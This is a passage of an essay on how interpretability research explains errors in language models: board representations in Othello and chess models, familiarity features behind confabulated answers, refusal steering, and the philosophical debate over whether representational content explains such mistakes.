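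A version of the model trained on about 112,000 championship games made more mistakes of its own. Its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, and the probes got at least 9.4% of its squares wrong. These results would be expected if wrong boards caused the illegal moves, but also if the model hardly used a board. Keyon Vafa and other researchers found evidence for the second possibility. They showed that a championship model can predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board, according to *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026).

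### "Black" or "mine"

Even where the edits worked, it was unclear what the edited states meant. Li and colleagues had labelled squares "black", "white" or "empty". Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead labelled them "mine", "yours" or "empty", relative to the player whose turn it was. Linear probes for black and white never got more than 75% of squares right, while those for "mine" and "yours" reached 99.6%. This is because a single direction in the activations stands for black discs on black's turns and white discs on white's turns, and a linear probe for "black" cannot switch between the two.

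Nanda and colleagues could then change a disc by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations. The average error was 0.10, about the same as the 0.12 they report for the older method, and down from 2.72 without an edit. They could also erase discs, with an average error of 0.02.

On black's turn, turning a white disc black and turning "yours" into "mine" are the same change, so a single successful edit can't distinguish the two readings. The evidence for "mine" is that the same direction works on both players' turns. Nonlinear probes can still read black and white with 98.7% accuracy, so the network also contains information about colour.

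The state could still have at least two other contents. Nanda and colleagues treated black as "mine" on odd-numbered moves and white on even-numbered ones. "Belongs to the player about to move" and "has the colour that usually moves at this point" differ after a player has no legal move and must pass, so testing positions after a pass could show which content fits the state better. The state might also be about the text rather than a board, for example about which squares can come next in the list. Geiger and colleagues avoid a similar question in their matching-pairs example by assuming that the inputs and outputs already have content. On one version of the text interpretation, the state only records which legal games could have led to this point. The unreachable boards count against that version, because no legal game leads to them and the model still followed the rules on them.

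The board could also explain only some of the model's mistakes. From about halfway through a game, the model sometimes settled on the right legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where all 64 squares became readable, and did so more often as the game went on. Editing the board still worked late in the game, with an average error of 0.11, so the model seems to use both the board and some shortcuts. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability the model gives to illegal moves also rises during the game, reaching 7.1% by move 58. The shortcuts may cause this rise, but nobody has shown that they do.

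### Illegal moves without any editing

Before researchers can explain the mistakes a network makes unaided, they have to find some. Cao and colleagues showed that linear probes can tell legal Othello moves from illegal ones and identify which rule an illegal move breaks. They then built a detector that needs no labels and measures how far the activations move from one turn to the next. Given one illegal and one legal move, it ranked the illegal one as more suspicious about 68% of the time, or 75% with a sparse autoencoder. But the model was trained only on legal games, so the detector may be responding to how unfamiliar the illegal moves are rather than to their illegality. Cao and colleagues didn't edit the model's internal states to see whether the illegal moves went away, and they leave claims about causes to future work.

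Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 small language models on records of chess games and looked for mistakes by having each one play black against adversaries that made only legal moves. On ordinary tests, the models trained on the most games made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time. But the strongest adversary, which always picked the move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply, forced an illegal move in 97% of its games against a model trained on 10 million random games.

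Another adversary tested whether illegal moves came from a wrong internal board. It chose the legal moves that made a board probe's reading as inaccurate as possible, which should have worked well if wrong boards were the cause. Against the same model it succeeded in 54% of games, while choosing legal moves at random succeeded in 67%.

Balogh and Jelasity also checked how many of the illegal moves that this adversary provoked would have been legal on the board the probe read. The share was between 26% and 58% in models with the smallest training sets, and between 2% and 19% in those with the largest. So in the models with the largest training sets, at least 81% of these moves were also illegal on the probe's board. (The paper's text and caption describe this share in opposite ways. The reading here follows the caption, because only the caption fits the paper's conclusion.)

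The evidence suggests that most of these models don't normally use the board that the probe reads from their activations. If so, their illegal moves can't be explained as lapses in which they had the right board and ignored it. In the final layer, the changes to the activations that would most improve the probe's reading were almost unrelated to those that would most improve the predicted move. Training a model and its probe together made little difference to how often the model made illegal moves, and had mixed effects on the share of illegal moves that fit the probe's board. Among models trained on 16 million human games, that share fell from 19% to 2% for those trained to predict the next token, but rose from 9% to 14% for those trained to predict all the legal moves at once.

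The results for Othello and chess may not conflict. Balogh and Jelasity read the model's representation of the board only from the last layer, where it could be a leftover copy of one that earlier layers had used. In Othello, researchers edited the middle layers and saw the moves change. Similar edits in the chess models would show whether they use a board representation anywhere. Until someone tries this, we can't tell whether these models ignored a representation they normally use, had a wrong one somewhere else, or never had one they could use.

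Even without the answer, a program could block any move that is illegal on the probe's board, which would have stopped most of these mistakes. But it would also block some legal moves when the probe was wrong.

Mistakes in chess commentary show why it is risky to infer a model's internal states from its errors alone. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) examined such mistakes in large language models. Models with downloadable weights often put pieces on the wrong squares or suggested illegal moves, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 largely avoided these mistakes but lost track of the position in variations several moves long. The paper concludes that the downloadable models have weak internal representations of the board. That may be true, but a model with an accurate internal board could make the same mistakes if its later layers didn't use it. Giving the models tools that check the board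 and the rules removed most of the simple errors, but this doesn't identify the cause either, because a tool that puts the right answer into the text could make up for any of the three failures.

### Made-up answers about familiar names

Chatbots sometimes invent an answer when they could have said that they don't know. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, produces its outputs, and proposed an explanation that cites a wrong internal state. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, the model declines to answer by default, but features that respond to familiar subjects suppress this default. If a name activates these features but the model lacks the fact in question, it may make something up.

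IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes an experiment with an invented person, Michael Batkin. The model at first declined to answer a question about him. When the researchers artificially added signals of familiarity, it began to make up an answer. Here too the experimenters caused the error. Whether the same thing happens when the model makes up an answer unaided depends partly on what the features mean:

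| Situation | "This name is familiar" | "An answer is stored" | "A true answer is stored" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented name, familiarity added | False | False | False |
| Famous person, no stored answer | True | False | False |
| Famous person, stored answer wrong | True | True | False |

The features were wrong on all three readings in the Batkin experiment, so the experiment can't distinguish between them. Anthropic's account was meant to explain the case in the second row. If the features mean that the name is familiar, they are correct in that case, and the mistake comes later, when the model moves from a familiar name to an answer, much as Dennett suggested for the frog. The model misrepresented what it had stored, and made something up as a result, only if the features mean that an answer is stored.

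Earlier work on Google's Gemma models found similar states. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to find directions in the activations that distinguish names the model recognises from names it doesn't. Pushing the activations along these directions could make the model refuse questions about people whose names it recognised, or invent facts about people whose names it didn't. This shows that the model uses these states, but both changes made its output worse, and neither corrected a mistake the model had made on its own.

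Ferrando and colleagues found the directions in the model before its chat training, and the same directions affected refusals afterwards. They suggest that chat training gave an existing mechanism a new use. Adding the directions for unknown names also disrupts the parts of the network that normally move facts about a name to the end of the prompt, which makes the refusals harder to interpret. The model might refuse because a state now marks the name as unfamiliar, or because the intervention has stopped it from retrieving the facts.

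A forum post, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, gives an example of the third row. The model confidently puts the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when it processes Arabic, and the steering works on this false answer too. So later layers treat the features the same way whether or not the stored answer is true. That makes "a true answer is stored" less attractive as a reading of what the features represent, though a defender could say that the features are wrong about the Eiffel Tower.

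A better test would compare two questions about the same famous person, one the model can answer and one it can't. If the features are equally active for both, they are probably about the name. If they are weaker for the question the model can't answer, they carry some information about the answer, and researchers could check whether weakening them further turns an invented answer into a refusal.

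### When a correction changes only the opening words

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) tried to repair made-up answers that models had given unaided. One of the study's 784 questions was who won the Academy Award for best actor at the 1968 ceremony. The answer is Rod Steiger, but Qwen3-1.7B confidently named someone else. Across all the questions, the model answered 235 correctly and 402 incorrectly, and refused to answer 147.

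Kazei recorded the model's activations just before its first word. A linear probe on these activations predicted whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer, and it beat the best prediction from the question alone by 7.4 percentage points. For Gemma 2 2B the advantage was 16.3 points. When Kazei pushed the activations towards refusal, most of the wrong answers began like refusals, typically with the word "As".

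The state that Kazei pushed may mean no more than "start with a refusal phrase", even though the push appeared to correct a wrong indication that the model could answer. In Qwen, only about a third of the refusal openings that the push produced turned into complete refusals. In the rest, the model went back to giving an answer. About a third of the answers also became refusals when Kazei made the model start with the same opening words but left its activations alone. A push in the opposite direction turned most refusals into made-up answers but left correct answers as they were, which also suggests that the state doesn't control what the model can recall.

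The refusals may have had little to do with missing knowledge. All 147 were for questions about events after the model's training data ended, and nearly all such questions mentioned a year. The model refused none of the obscure questions about earlier events, though it failed on about two thirds of them.

Kazei looked for a feature that marked made-up answers in Qwen and found none. On Kazei's account, the model tries to answer by default and makes something up when it lacks the fact, so no internal state falsely represents someone else as the winner of the award. Researchers can therefore get the model to refuse, but they can't correct its answer without supplying Steiger's name. A feature that one autoencoder misses may still exist, so failing to find one is weaker evidence than a successful correction would have been.

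Earlier studies reported that probes could predict with 80–90% accuracy whether a model's answer would be right, but Kazei points out that such probes may be picking up how hard the question is. In Qwen, the activations improved on predictions from the question alone by only 2.4 points. Llama 3.2 3B may be different, since its activations improved on such predictions by 21 to 25 points on two standard sets of questions, and most of this advantage remained when Kazei applied a probe from one set to another. One stage of Meta's training taught the Llama 3 models to refuse questions they had answered confidently and wrongly.

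When Llama gives a wrong answer, its activations often contain information that predicts the error. This may be another case where a model has a correct internal state but doesn't use it. But the steering results are for Qwen and Gemma, so they don't show whether Llama uses this information. All of these models are small, and larger ones may work differently.

### What similar activations cannot establish

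Comparing a network with others might help show what it represents. If many networks process the world in the same way, perhaps they all have it right. Landau and Keren criticise a claim of this kind, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and other researchers put forward in 2024. According to this hypothesis, large models are converging on a shared picture of reality. Huh and his colleagues had found that larger and better models are more alike in which inputs they represent as similar, even if one model processes images and another text.

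Comparisons like this leave out what the rest of the network does with the activations. Suppose that an Othello network uses one number for a certain square, +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Another network has the opposite numbers. We can measure how similar each network treats two positions by multiplying its numbers for them:

| | Position A | Position B | Position C | A × B | A × C | B × C |
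|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True state of the square | Mine | Mine | Yours | | | |
| First network | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Second network | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The similarities match perfectly. If the second network's later layers treat −1 as "mine", both networks are right every time. If they treat +1 as "mine", the second network is wrong every time. If they don't use the number at all, the number may not represent the square. The comparison gives the same result in all three cases, so we can't use it to find out which of the three failures caused a mistake.

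Some of the agreement may also be accidental, because spurious correlations become more common as models grow. Landau and Keren report that when Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many of the similarities that had supported the hypothesis disappeared. Some local agreement remained, which Gröger and colleagues call "Aristotelian" rather than "Platonic".

A shared world is a reasonable explanation for the remaining agreement. Landau and Keren accept a modest version of the hypothesis, in which models come to share a statistical picture of whatever produces their data. But two models trained on the same misleading data could share a wrong picture.

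### Whether content does any explaining

One can accept the results of all these experiments and still deny that content explains the mistakes. Egan argues that the mechanism and facts about its surroundings explain them. On her view, talk of what a state represents is a gloss that helps people see how the mechanism accounts for the ability they wanted to understand.

Egan's main example is a component in David Marr's theory of vision. It calculates how brightness changes from point to point in an image. This mathematical description would be just as accurate if the component were part of an ear. Vision scientists say that it represents edges because, in our surroundings, sharp changes in brightness often mark the boundaries of objects. In poor light a shadow may produce the same result, and they then say that the component has misrepresented the shadow as an edge. But it has done the same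 calculation as always. On Egan's view, it misrepresents only relative to the task of seeing what is where.

Egan imagines a planet where light behaves differently and an identical component responds to shadows, helping creatures there to see. Scientists there would say that it represents shadows. A textbook for both planets could say that it represents "edgedows", a category that covers edges and shadows, but readers would find this less helpful. Egan concludes that the choice of content depends partly on what readers want explained.

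On this view, the edited Othello network did its arithmetic correctly. The numbers in its activations and weights are enough to predict every illegal move, and calling the network "wrong about a square" only relates those moves to a game we care about. Egan does allow for errors in the arithmetic itself. If a faulty chip added two numbers incorrectly, the network would misrepresent their sum, whatever its task was.

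Defenders of content reply that the arithmetic leaves out a pattern. Li and colleagues edited the board by making many small changes to the activations, while Nanda and colleagues added a single vector. These changes and their effects differ numerically, but both made the model's moves fit the same false board. Somebody who knows this can predict the moves after an untried edit, including on boards that no legal game could produce. Shea explains the route of his lost rat in the same way. Egan herself notes that scientists use characteristic patterns of error to work out what an animal's states are doing.

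Egan can answer that her explanations include general facts about the surroundings as well as the mechanism, such as that sharp changes in brightness usually mark boundaries. For the Othello model, the corresponding fact is that certain activations normally match the squares of the board. Given this fact, one can predict the same moves without using the word "represents".

That answer works, but it concedes most of what the defenders wanted. The match between activations and squares is a fact about the model that researchers discovered, and they could have found no match. That fact doesn't settle why a mismatch counts as an error. Egan's appeal to the task is one explanation, but it competes with appeals to other norms of correctness, such as training history.

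Egan has a stronger case about very fine differences in content. In a comment on Gualtiero's *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a blog post about theories of content, she points out that whatever natural relation connects a mental state with cows also connects it with "undetached cow parts". Another commenter replies that the visual system evolved to track whole objects, because whole objects feature in the most natural explanation of why it evolved. No edit to the Othello model could distinguish "this disc is mine" from "these undetached disc parts are mine", but both contents predict the same illegal moves, so we can explain a mistake without choosing between them. We do have to choose between "this name is familiar" and "an answer is stored", because they locate the error in different places and suggest different repairs.
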